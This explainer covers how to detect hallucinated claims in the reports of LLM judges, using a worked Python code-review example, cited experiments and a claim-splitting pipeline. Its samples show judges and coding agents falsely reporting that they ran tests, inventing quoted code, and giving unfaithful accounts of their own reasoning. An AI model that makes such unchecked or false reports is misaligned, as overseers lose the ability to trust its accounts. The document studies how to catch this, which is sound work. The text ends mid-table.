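# Detecting hallucinated claims by LLM judges

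## LLM judges and the claims they make

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used to evaluate a piece of work, called the artifact. The artifact can be a code change, an essay, a mathematical proof or the record of what another AI system did. The judge's verdict is its conclusion (a score, a ranking, a pass or fail), and its report is everything it writes, including the verdict and the reasons for it.

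An LLM judge's report usually contains factual claims as well as opinions. The judge may write that a file has five functions, that line 21 contains a security hole, or that it ran the tests. Anyone can check such claims against the file or a log of what the judge did. Some turn out to be unsupported, and these are called hallucinated claims. Detecting them is a separate task from deciding whether the judge's verdict was good.

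People use LLM judges because the alternatives are slow or crude. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators are expensive and often disagree, while older automatic metrics, which score an output against fixed rules or a reference text, struggle with open-ended writing. A language model can apply written criteria to as many outputs as the budget allows.

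### What goes in and what comes out

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function:

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

Here $X_n$ stands for the $n$ artifacts under evaluation, $C$ for the context that comes with them (instructions, criteria, worked examples), $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $R$ for the output. With one artifact the judge gives an absolute assessment, with two it compares them, and with more it ranks them. The output may be a number, a label, a ranking or an explanation in prose. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) divides the output into the result, an explanation of the reasoning behind it, and feedback on how to improve the artifact. Most factual claims are in the explanation and the feedback. Judges are usually tested on their agreement with human ratings, which mostly concerns the result, so a judge can pass even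 when much of its explanation is invented.

LLM judges often receive little information. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) note in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that general-purpose judges get the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with scoring criteria or a reference answer. Standard templates have no slot for the policy the judged system had to follow or the tools it called.

You et al. distinguish a passive judge, which decides from the fixed packet it is given, from an active one, which first gathers evidence by opening files, running code or looking things up. The software around an active judge can keep a tool log, a record of the files the judge opened and the commands it ran. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, stress that a coding agent does not write its own log, which makes the log worth comparing with the agent's account of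 itself. The same is true of a judge's log. A passive judge has no tools, so if it claims "I ran the tests", the claim is false and needs no further checking.

### Where people use judges

LLM judges are most familiar from benchmarks. MT-Bench, an early test of chat models, used an LLM judge to choose the better of two answers, and developers now often use judges' verdicts to compare models.

Code review is probably where most working programmers encounter an LLM judge. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on its code-hosting site. At the software company Atlassian, an LLM reviewer produces over 40,000 comments a month, according to *HalluJudge*, a study of hallucinated review comments by Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026). The AI company Anthropic describes its tool in *Bringing Code Review to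 Claude Code*. Several agents look for bugs, then try to verify them to filter out false alarms, and a person still approves the change. Anthropic reports that the share of its code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this figure doesn't show how many of the comments were correct.

Judges also supply rewards in training, where a developer adjusts a model to produce outputs that the judge scores highly. They also help people oversee AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with tools. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour, an LLM judge checks each agent's recorded actions and reports against the execution record. The evaluator in *DecepEval* (2026) extracts the claims in an agent's final report and compares each with what the agent had observed. It treats the truthfulness of the report separately from the quality of the work.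 A judge's report should be checked in the same way, since a judge is also a model writing about what it found and did.

### A small file and a report on it

Suppose a developer asks an active judge to review the following file, `inventory.py`.

```python
import csv
import sqlite3

def connect(path):
    """Open the inventory database."""
    return sqlite3.connect(path)

def load_items(path):
    handle = open(path, newline="")
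    items = {}
    for row in csv.DictReader(handle):
        items[row["name"]] = int(row["quantity"])
    handle.close()
    return items

def find_item(conn, name):
    """Return the stored row for one item, or None."""
    query = "SELECT name, quantity FROM items WHERE name = ?"
    return conn.execute(query, (name,)).fetchone()

def add_stock(items, name, quantity):
    if quantity < 0:
        raise ValueError("quantity must not be negative")
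    items[name] = items.get(name, 0) + quantity
    return items
```

The tool log has a single entry: the judge opened `inventory.py`. The judge's verdict is "request changes", and its report makes six claims.

- (A) "The file has five functions, three without docstrings."
- (B) "Line 21 builds SQL by joining strings: `query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`."
- (C) "I ran the tests and all pass."
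- (D) "No function validates its input."
- (E) "`load_items` leaves the file open if parsing fails."
- (F) "The module is hard to maintain."

A is false because two of the file's four functions (`load_items` and `add_stock`) lack a docstring, the short description that Python programmers put under a function's first line.

B is also false, and it is more alarming because joining a user's text into a database query lets a hostile user rewrite the query, an attack called SQL injection. The real line 21 has a question mark where the name goes, and the database library treats whatever fills that slot as data. The line in the report does not appear anywhere in the file. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues give a similar example of a hallucinated comment. An LLM commenting on a code change warned of SQL injection and recommended prepared statements, which is sensible advice in general, but the change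 made one call asynchronous and touched no SQL.

C fails against the log because the log contains no test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found the same problem in a real coding agent's summary. The agent wrote "All tests pass" but had only read files and searched the text of the test files, without starting a test runner.

D is false because `add_stock` rejects negative quantities. E is true because if a row holds "ten" where a number should be, line 14 raises an error and execution never reaches `handle.close()`. Python may close the file later, when it discards the handle, but the function doesn't. F is a semantic judgement, which is a claim about meaning, quality or behaviour that no text search or count can settle.

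A claim is a single statement in the report, about the artifact or the judge's actions, that could be true or false. It is grounded if the artifact or the record of the judge's actions supports it, and hallucinated if the judge states it as fact without that support. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues require the evidence to fully entail the claim, so a partly correct claim doesn't count as grounded. Claim A fails this standard even though some functions do lack docstrings. They also label a whole comment hallucinated if it contains one ungrounded claim. Applying that rule would label the entire report on `inventory.py` hallucinated, including E, its one useful finding, which is a good reason to check each claim separately.

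Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go beyond it, and they warn that a lack of support does not by itself make a claim false. The evidence contradicts B. The second half of C, "All pass", goes beyond the evidence, because the log doesn't show whether the tests pass, and they might.

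### Is it true, and did the judge check?

Whether a judge's claim is true and whether the judge checked it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A claim is unchecked if the judge made it without inspecting the evidence that would settle it, and an unchecked claim can still be true by luck. The statement "all tests pass" can be true or false, and the judge may or may not have checked it in either case.

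| | The judge checked | The judge did not check |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | It ran the tests, and they passed. | It ran nothing, but the tests would have passed. |
| **False** | It ran the tests, two failed, and it misread the output. | It ran nothing, and two tests would have failed. |

A developer who runs the tests learns which row the claim is in, which exposes both kinds of false claim. Running the tests can't distinguish the two cells of the top row, because the tests pass in both. That requires evidence of what the judge did, such as the tool log.

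A true claim is still a problem if the judge made it without checking. Suppose one code change in twenty breaks a test. A judge that writes "all tests pass" every time, without looking, will have an excellent record because it is right 19 times out of 20, but it will be wrong whenever a change breaks a test, which is when someone needs to know.

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this difference directly in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*. They gave two language models the logs of AI agents working in a simulated bank and asked, among other things, which earlier record an agent had cited for a detail of its action. In one case the agent cited only the label "in-3", and one version of the evidence omitted the table that linked such labels to records. Without the table, the justified answer was that the evidence didn't settle the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead guessed, correctly,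 that the record was a bill the agent had read earlier. It gave the same answer when it had the table, and there the evidence supported it.

Across the 28 cases that needed the missing table, Sonnet made 26 unsupported assertions, and 22 of those matched the full record. Supplying the table raised the number of answers justified by the evidence from 26 to 49 out of 64, but the number matching the full record rose only from 46 to 49. Measuring correctness alone can therefore hide most of a judge's guessing. All 64 cases came from one simulated environment, so the counts are a poor guide to how often judges guess elsewhere.

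Some cases also fall in the bottom left of the table. Even when given the linking table, Sonnet gave 15 answers out of 64 that the evidence did not justify. A log entry showing that a judge opened the right file therefore does not prove that the judge read it correctly. Claim A is an example, since the judge did open `inventory.py`.

### Precision and recall

A checker is a program, model or person that tests a claim after the judge has made it. It can mistakenly flag a good claim or miss a bad one. Precision and recall measure these mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are bad, and recall is the share of bad claims that the checker flags.

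Excluding F, the report on `inventory.py` has four bad claims (A, B, C and D) and one good one (E). If a checker flags A, B and E, two of its three flags are right, so its precision is 2/3. It catches two of the four bad claims, so its recall is 1/2.

A checker can easily score well on precision or recall alone. If it flags everything, its recall is perfect and its precision equals the share of items that are bad. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues labelled 143 review comments by hand and found that 32 were hallucinated, so flagging all 143 would give a precision of about 0.22. Flagging all five claims above would give 0.8. A precision figure therefore doesn't transfer from a setting where bad claims are common to one where they are rare.

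Recall and precision also describe judges, which can be confusing. Kumar and colleagues define a judge's recall as the share of real defects it finds, and its precision as the share of its complaints that point to a real defect. A good checker can raise a judge's precision by removing false complaints, but it can't add defects the judge never mentioned. If it wrongly removes a true complaint like E, the judge's effective recall falls.

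### Right verdicts, false reasons

The judge's verdict on `inventory.py`, "request changes", is defensible because `load_items` has a fault. But four of the six claims in the judge's report are hallucinated, and anyone who scored only the verdict would miss them and mark the judge correct.

Training can reward exactly this. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge of mathematical proofs at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Experts scored each proof $s$ as 0, 0.5 or 1, the judge predicted a score $s'$, and, provided the output had the required format, the reward was

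$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

If experts scored a proof 0, a judge that predicts 0 receives the full reward of 1 whether it identifies the real gap or invents one, because the reward formula doesn't account for the judge's reasons. The researchers noticed this flaw and added a second evaluation, called meta-verification, which checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score.

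False reasons may do little harm to someone who only needs a pass or fail, but most readers of a report act on the reasons. A developer who trusts B may spend an hour looking for an injection flaw or, worse, rewrite a safe query. One who trusts C may skip the tests. Yang and colleagues call this second effect false assurance, and they measured some of the extra work it causes when coding agents report on their own work. After a user challenged an unfaithful claim, resolving it took another 4.3 user messages on average.

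When a model revises its work using a judge's report, it can carry the judge's errors into the revision. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers on an instruction-following test using reports from a judge that could not see the instructions. The share of constraints that the answers satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. When they instead told the system to revise without a report, the share rose to 87%, and when they gave it an accurate list of the failures, the share rose to 90%. Hiding the whole task from the judge is harsher than most real deployments, but the share fell nearly as much when the judge saw the user's request without the constraints.

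Readers also can't count on false reasons to look false. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested seven models on five benchmarks to see whether their justifications help a rater tell right answers from wrong ones. Larger models and further training made the answers more accurate, but the justifications became no more useful for spotting errors, and sometimes less useful. Rewording the justifications or adding calibrated expressions of confidence didn't help, but adding relevant information from outside the justification did.

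## Why judges report what they have not checked

A language model writes a report one token (often a word or part of one) at a time, picking a likely next token given the text so far. "I ran the tests and all pass" is a likely sentence in a code review. The model can write it without having run the tests, because nothing in the process makes the model check for a test run.

A judge is more likely to make a claim it hasn't checked when it lacks some or all of the material needed to check it, when it has already committed to a verdict, or when the claim requires counting. Training can make unchecked claims more likely in all these cases if it rewards only the verdict, as DeepSeek's first reward for its proof judge did.

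### Material the judge never saw

Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on a case from RAGTruth, a collection of assistants' answers in which human annotators marked the errors. A user had asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't settle the cost. The reply looked careful on its own, and the judge found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs without the passages. When the researchers also gave it the passages, the judge flagged the reply because the first passage gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot.

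A better model can't fully escape this problem. A judge that sees only the reply $y$ computes $J(y)$, while one that also sees the retrieved passages $w$ computes $J(y, w)$. The reply is wrong given $w$ but would be right given other passages, $w'$, that do leave the cost open. $J(y)$ has the same input in both cases, so it can't distinguish them, and if it gives the same verdict both times, one verdict is wrong. General knowledge may help the model guess which passages are more likely, but it is still guessing about text it hasn't read.

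Kumar and colleagues measured the effect on seven public datasets, running the same judges with and without the source. The cleanest comparison comes from one of the seven, LLM-AggreFact, which has human labels for whether a document supports a claim. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of bad items flagged} + \text{share of good items left alone}\right)$$

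Random guessing scores 0.5. On 1,100 claims, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Without the document, the best and worst judges were only 0.022 apart, although the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

When a judge checked news summaries without the source article, it flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but it also flagged 80% of the correct ones. Each of these false alarms is a hallucinated claim. With the article, the judge flagged 31% of correct sentences and found slightly fewer of the real errors, so the article helped only by reducing false alarms.

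Giving the judge something other than the true source can make matters worse:

- When the researchers swapped in the source for a different question, false alarms on error-free answers rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per answer. The true source brought them down to 7.5.
- When they added a correct, human-written summary beside the news article, false alarms on correct sentences rose from 31% to 70%. A good summary leaves things out, and the judge apparently treated whatever it left out as unsupported.
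- When they showed the judge a question and an answer but no source, it flagged 54% of correct answers, against 20% when it saw the answer alone.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the last result occurs because the question leads the model to form its own answer and then mark down anything that differs. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two prompts also differed in wording. A correct reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference and 0.852 with the source material.

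False alarms also explain most of the damage in the revision experiment described earlier, where a system did worse with reports from a judge that couldn't see the instructions than when it was simply told to revise. The system repaired about as many constraints with the reports (90) as without them (98), but it broke 331 previously satisfied constraints with the reports and only 56 without them. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331, and the system broke the other 146 through edits aimed at something else. Over three rounds on a smaller set, the pass rate fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

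A blind judge is not always worse than no judge. On arithmetic problems, the bare instruction to revise did the most harm, lowering the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%, while the blind judge's reports lowered it to 85%. A model can check its answer against an instruction by rereading the instruction, but when told to revise a finished calculation for no stated reason, it may just change a right answer.

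All three researchers work at a company, Hosho, and the record of their own predictions is a reason for some caution. They wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant runs and tested 81. Only 32 met the bar they had set, though 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when they were written. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from a theory of regulation failed, but the basic gap between judges that had the source and judges that didn't held up much better.

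The gap on RAGTruth also depends on the scoring method. When a small model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. When any overlapping quotation counted as a match, the share fell from 95% to 92%, because a judge that quotes nearly everything will overlap with most errors by chance. The LLM-AggreFact figures don't require this matching, so they are more reliable.

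### Material the judge saw only in part

Most judges get an incomplete version of the source. Software cuts long files to fit a limit, a screenshot shows only what fits on the screen, and a long history reaches the judge as a summary.

Even a careful reading can produce a false claim if part of the file is missing. Claim D in the report on `inventory.py` is "No function validates its input". If the software had cut the file off after `find_item`, D would have been a fair description of the three visible functions, none of which validates its input. But D covers the whole file, so it would have been false because the missing `add_stock` does validate its input. Claims that something is absent are especially prone to this error, because one unseen line can make them false.

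Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested how models judge AI agents' work from partial records. They showed seven models about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks, each as a full record, a reduced version, and a version with the missing part restored. The agent's actions and the correct verdict were the same in all three versions. They reduced the records in three ways. One merged several tool calls and their results into one high-level step. Another hid part of the work behind a hand-off to a second agent, so the judge saw only what that agent returned. The third replaced older steps with a marker and kept the recent ones.

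They then counted how many correct verdicts the reduction destroyed:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts right on the full record but not on the reduced one}}{\text{verdicts right on the full record}}$$

A missing or unusable verdict counts as "not right". The rate was 31.0% for merged steps, 30.9% for hand-offs and 20.3% for shortened history. The last figure is weak evidence about summaries written by a model, which may keep more of the useful detail than a marker does but may also introduce errors.

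When steps were merged, judges that gave a verdict directly lost 16.4% of their correct verdicts. Nearly all of these became wrong verdicts, and the judges declined to answer in only 0.7% of cases. When the prompt told the judge to list its evidence first and assess whether it was sufficient, wrong verdicts fell from 15.8% to 10.6%, but the judge gave no usable verdict in another 24.0% of cases. A version that audited its own first judgement gave no usable verdict in 39.9%.

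The direct judge scores highest on the main measure, which counts a lucky guess as a success and an admission of insufficient evidence as a failure. Yun and colleagues found with their bank logs that a judge can be right about a record it can't see. Someone who wants to trust the judge's reasons would often prefer no verdict to a lucky guess, though a system that returns no answer a quarter of the time also has obvious drawbacks.

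Restoring the hidden part of the record recovered 85.5% of the failures and spoiled 5.2% of the verdicts that had survived. Some of the original failures were ordinary instability. In a follow-up on two models and two benchmarks, Sheshanarayana and Goli asked again with the same reduced record and recovered between 22.5% and 33.1% of failures. Restoring the names of the tools without their inputs and outputs recovered 34.0% to 53.9%, well short of the 73.6% to 82.5% recovered by restoring everything.

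A judge doesn't always need the full source. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, and it kept 98% of the recall it had with the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When they removed only those sentences from the source, false alarms nearly tripled. A short extract can be safe if it contains the passage that matters, but choosing that passage can go wrong.

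Even a judge that has everything it needs may not use it. On long-document summaries, providing the full source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging cut accuracy to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. A simpler change worked better on the shorter answers. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88, but lowered recall by half a point.

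### Reasons written after the verdict

Each token a judge writes depends only on the tokens before it, so if it writes "request changes" and then explains why, the written explanation can't have produced the verdict. The model may have reached the verdict by reasoning beforehand, but it may also be giving the reasons that usually follow those words. Claim B fits this pattern, since SQL injection is a stock reason for rejecting database code.

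It is hard to observe directly whether a reason caused a verdict, so a more practical test is to change something irrelevant and see whether the verdict and the reasons change too. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) did this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* by putting labels on pairs of summaries. In most of their tests, the same language model had written both summaries, so the two were similar in quality. Two people compared the pairs for 100 documents, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

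One label marked a summary as the work of an LLM. The other, "TradML", marked it as the work of an older program that builds summaries by copying sentences from the document. There were five conditions:

- **Blind:** the judge sees no labels.
- **Truth:** the first summary carries the LLM label and the second the TradML label.
- **Flip:** the two labels change places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry credible-looking badges that convey nothing about quality.
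- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides under Flip, then sees the Truth labels and can revise.

The names don't fit well when one model wrote both summaries, because even the "Truth" labels are half false. The table shows how many times in 1,000 comparisons each judge preferred the first summary when the prompt asked for a verdict followed by a short explanation. The last column gives the share of verdicts that changed after the reveal.

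| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo | Changed in Reveal-After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 82% |

Without labels, the judges split roughly evenly between the two summaries. Adding labels, even a meaningless badge, ended the even split. The Flip column, where the labels change places, is harder to interpret. A judge that favours whatever carries the LLM label should switch to the second summary, but all five still preferred the first. The main text describes this as almost no effect from the misleading labels, while the appendix describes it as a strong effect. The experiment shows that labels affect these judges' choices, but not that the judges follow what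 the labels mean.

Tapwal and colleagues also wanted to know whether the reasons move when the verdict doesn't. They took the cases where a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels and compared the two explanations. A separate model turned each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings in similar directions. For explanations $x$ and $y$, with $\cos(x, y)$ measuring how closely their vectors align, the drift is

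$$\delta(x, y) = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}$$

Drift ranges from 0 for identical directions to 1 for opposite directions. The average drift was between 0.75 and 0.81 across the five judges, which Tapwal and colleagues read as substantial rewriting. These values seem too high for the formula, because a drift of 0.75 needs a cosine of −0.5. The two explanations would have to point in largely opposite directions, which would be strange for two short accounts of the same choice between the same texts.

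Another check was whether the wording of the judges' explanations leaned towards the favoured label. Mistral scored highest at about 0.43, Llama scored 0.25 to 0.35, and the other three scored 0.10 or less. On this scale, 0.43 means that fewer than half of Mistral's explanations were closer to the favoured label than to the other one. This is weak evidence that the judges tailored their reasons to the labels.

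A further test, in which the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, gives more believable drift figures. Explanations under the plain prompt drifted by 0.14 to 0.18. A prompt that told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency increased the drift to between 0.22 and 0.28, although the researchers had expected it to help. Under that prompt, 48% to 70% of the explanations echoed the planted cue, compared with 30% to 55% under the plain prompt. Perhaps a list of criteria gives the judge more headings under which to praise the longer text.

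### Proof before preference

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy, which they call proof before preference, that reverses the order. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, supporting every note with a quotation or reference, without giving a verdict. The notes are then locked. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only these notes, and the total decides the ranking. A closing justification must refer to the notes.

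With this order, the labels made almost no difference. The judges declared ties on 824 to 937 of the 1,000 pairs under Blind and on 825 to 925 under Truth. The plain prompt also allowed ties, but no judge declared one. After the reveal, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed. Drift on the padded summaries fell to between 0.08 and 0.11.

These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because nearly all the pairs really were ties. A judge that answered "tie" every time would pass the same test without reading anything. Proof before preference also has to pick the better summary when one is clearly better, but Tapwal and colleagues don't report its results separately for pairs that clearly differed in quality. The judges were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the results have no confidence intervals, so the same numbers may not hold for a current commercial judge.

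Even so, this order would help with a report like the one on `inventory.py`. The judge would have to quote the line that builds the SQL query before rejecting the file. It could still make the line up, since the protocol doesn't compare quotations with the source, but someone else could then search the file for the quoted text.

### Made-up accounts of the judge's own work

Claim C, "I ran the tests and all pass", is about what the judge did. Some recent evidence suggests that a model's claims about its own actions deserve no more trust than its claims about the contents of a file, even though we might trust a colleague to describe their own morning.

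In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a reason for omitting an expected item into a model's reasoning, then asked the model to explain its answer. They used three open models that write out their reasoning before answering, and 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without the insertion, the models included the expected item, Einstein in this example, in more than 99% of answers. The researchers then added a sentence about leaving Einstein out, worded as if the model had written it. Some of these sentences gave an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans, and others gave a plausible one, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups.

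The insertion lowered the share of answers that included the expected item to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the kind of reason. The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item, and counted how often it gave the planted reason as its own.

| Model | Admitted an extreme reason | Admitted a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
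| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Otherwise the models typically gave a respectable but unrelated explanation, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists who deserve a mention. In the smallest model, Hao and colleagues found that internal activity during these explanations correlated most strongly with a pattern linked to pleasing the user (up to 0.56), compared with up to 0.41 for one linked to dishonesty. That would fit a model that produces the kind of answer that seems expected, though a correlation in one model can't establish this.

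The admission rates are probably somewhat too low. The researchers counted an admission only if the model both restated the planted reason and took responsibility for it. They also give two accounts of when they asked the model why it had omitted an item. In one, they asked only after the model had left the item out. In the other, they asked after all 30,000 answers. If the second is right, they sometimes asked DeepSeek-R1 why it had omitted an item that it had in fact listed, so it had nothing to admit.

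Making a list is also very different from reviewing code, and nobody plants reasons in an ordinary judge. The narrower lesson that carries over is that a model can give a fluent but inaccurate account of its own conduct, even when the real reason is in its written reasoning. If a developer doubts claim C and asks the judge whether it really ran the tests, the answer is another claim of the same kind and needs the same evidence.

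### Counts made at a glance

Claim A, "The file has five functions, three without docstrings", can be wrong even if the judge has the whole file and no verdict to justify. The model receives the file as tokens, not as the letters, lines or functions that a person would count. For example, the name `find_item` may be two or three tokens, and a run of spaces may be one.

To write "five" as the number of functions in a file, the model processes the file's tokens through a fixed number of layers and picks a likely next token. This calculation, called a forward pass, has no loop like the one an ordinary counting program uses to go through the whole file and add one to a total for each function. The model can learn patterns that usually give the right number, especially for small counts, but the result is an estimate.

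Counting is easier when the judge writes the items down. If it first lists `connect`, `load_items`, `find_item` and `add_stock` with a number beside each, the running total is in the text and each step only has to add one. The judge may still skip an item or list one twice, but a reader can see where. Models that reason before they answer can make such a list where the reader can't see it, so a reader can't tell from a bare "five" in the final report whether they did.

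Line references have the same weakness. If the software prints a number beside each line of the file, the judge can copy it. Otherwise the judge has to estimate how many lines came before, and the reference may be off by a few lines even when the finding is correct.

Kumar and colleagues' instruction-following test gives a rough idea of how judges handle properties that a program could check, such as length, letter case, keywords and format. One judge had both the requirements and the full response, but its free-text reports still wrongly complained about 52% of the requirements that the response satisfied. The researchers raised this figure by counting any complaint that appeared in at least one of three runs, but the rate was 60.5% when the judge chose from a fixed list of requirement types and a majority of runs decided. In a separate comparison, asking whether the response met every requirement,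 instead of whether it was good, lowered the rate from 55% to 41%. These figures combine requirements that need counting with those that don't, so they don't show how many of the false complaints were miscounts.

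## Splitting a judge's report into checkable claims

One sentence in a judge's report can need several checks. Checking Claim C, "I ran the tests and all pass", requires the tool log for the first half and a test run for the second. The first step is therefore to split the report into separate claims and record each claim's type, its location in the artifact and any evidence the judge offered.

### The claim record

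A claim record can be a few named fields in JSON, a text format that programs read easily. Here is one for the quotation in claim B:

```json
{
  "id": "B1",
  "claim": "Line 21 of inventory.py contains the quoted code.",
  "type": "quotation",
  "file": "inventory.py",
  "line": 21,
  "quoted_text": "query = \"SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = '\" + name + \"'\"",
  "stated_number": null,
  "command": null
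}
```

A record should contain only what the judge's report provides. Any field the report doesn't fill, such as a line number or a quotation, is marked `null`. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar format for regulatory documents, in which each finding lists a document, a segment and a quotation to compare with the source.

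The six claims about `inventory.py` become nine records. The table leaves out the file name, which is the same throughout.

| ID | Claim | Type | Line | Quoted text | Number | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The file has five functions. | count | – | – | 5 | – |
| A2 | Three functions in the file have no docstring. | count | – | – | 3 | – |
| B1 | Line 21 contains the quoted code. | quotation | 21 | `query = "SELECT * …` | – | – |
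| B2 | Line 21 builds SQL by joining strings. | structure | 21 | same as B1 | – | – |
| C1 | The judge ran the tests. | judge's action | – | – | – | not named |
| C2 | All the tests pass. | test result | – | – | – | not named |
| D | No function in the file validates its input. | absence | – | – | – | – |
| E | `load_items` leaves the file open if parsing fails. | behaviour | – | – | – | – |
| F | The module is hard to maintain. | quality | – | – | – | – |

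Only B includes a line number and a quotation, and both of its records are false. Citing evidence makes a claim easier to check but no more likely to be true.

### Which check each claim needs

| Claim type | Check | What it examines | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation or line reference | Text search | The exact text of the file | B1 |
| Count or code structure | Parser (a program that breaks code into its grammatical parts) | Functions, docstrings, expressions | A1, A2, B2 |
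| Behaviour or test result | Execution | What the code does when it runs | C2, E |
| Judge's own action | Tool log | Files opened and commands run | C1 |
| Absence, or a paraphrase of what the code does | Second model | The whole file, in search of a counterexample | D |
| Quality | Person | The file and what people need from it | F |

Checking a claim with the wrong method can produce a wrong answer that looks conclusive. A text search for "validate" in `inventory.py` finds nothing, which seems to confirm D, but `add_stock` does reject negative quantities.

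*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan et al., 2026) addresses a similar problem in checking peer reviews of research papers. A reviewer's criticism may rest on general knowledge, such as the claim that some method is a standard baseline. Checking that claim against the paper would wrongly lower its score, so the system first decides whether the paper alone is enough to determine whether the claim is true.

A simpler design checks every claim the same way. In a code-review prompt printed in *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automatic code review, a separate agent validates each issue the reviewer reports. This is easy to build, but it uses a language model to check even simple claims, such as a count of functions.

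### Does splitting improve accuracy?

Researchers usually trace this method to FActScore (Min et al., 2023), which uses a language model to break a text into short statements, each with one piece of information, and then checks each statement separately. Later results are mixed on whether splitting a text this way makes checking more accurate.

In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into two to four facts hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed effects on smaller checkers and multiplied the cost by two to four. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Tamber, Bao and colleagues tested many checkers on four sets of summaries. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% balanced accuracy on separate claims and about 77% on whole summaries. A small MiniCheck model did better on separate claims (68.8% against 62.5%). GPT-4o got different prompts for the two tasks, so splitting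 may not be the reason it scored lower on separate claims.

Splitting seems to help most when it gives a weak checker an easier question. Song and colleagues used Jev, a cheap model that returns the probability that a statement holds in a document. Given whole review comments about language-processing papers, Jev did no better than chance at telling wrong ones from correct ones. When GPT-5.5 split the comments first, Jev did about as well as GPT-5.5 did when given the comment and the paper together, at a quarter to half the cost. Both still did poorly, giving a wrong comment a lower score than a correct one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

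The evidence also has to match each sub-claim. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, had a model judge rumours from Twitter. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label, then averages across labels. The score was 0.564 without splitting and 0.627 when each sub-claim came with its own hand-picked evidence and a correct label. When they kept those labels but repeated all the evidence after every sub-claim, the score was 0.587, a gain over no splitting that could be due to chance.

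I expect the main benefit of splitting a judge's report to come from using the routing table to match each claim with a suitable checker, regardless of how splitting affects a single checker. For example, we need a tool log to check whether the judge ran the tests and a parser to check how many functions the code contains.

### How splitting goes wrong

A splitter can leave two claims merged, and a checker may then pass both on evidence for only one. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error with multipart statements. Suppose the tool log did show a test run, but with two failures. A checker given C unsplit might find the run and mark the whole sentence as supported.

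A splitter can also drop context. In a simple example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a sentence about Albert Einstein becomes two claims, and the second begins with "He". Replacing "He" with his name fixes this. A lost condition is harder to notice. If E becomes "`load_items` leaves the file open", a true claim becomes false, because the function closes the file when parsing succeeds.

The splitter may leave out claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, compared four splitters on answers from Microsoft Copilot. They measured how many extracted claims followed from the source text and how many of the text's checkable details the claims covered.

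| Splitter | Claims that follow from the source | Checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
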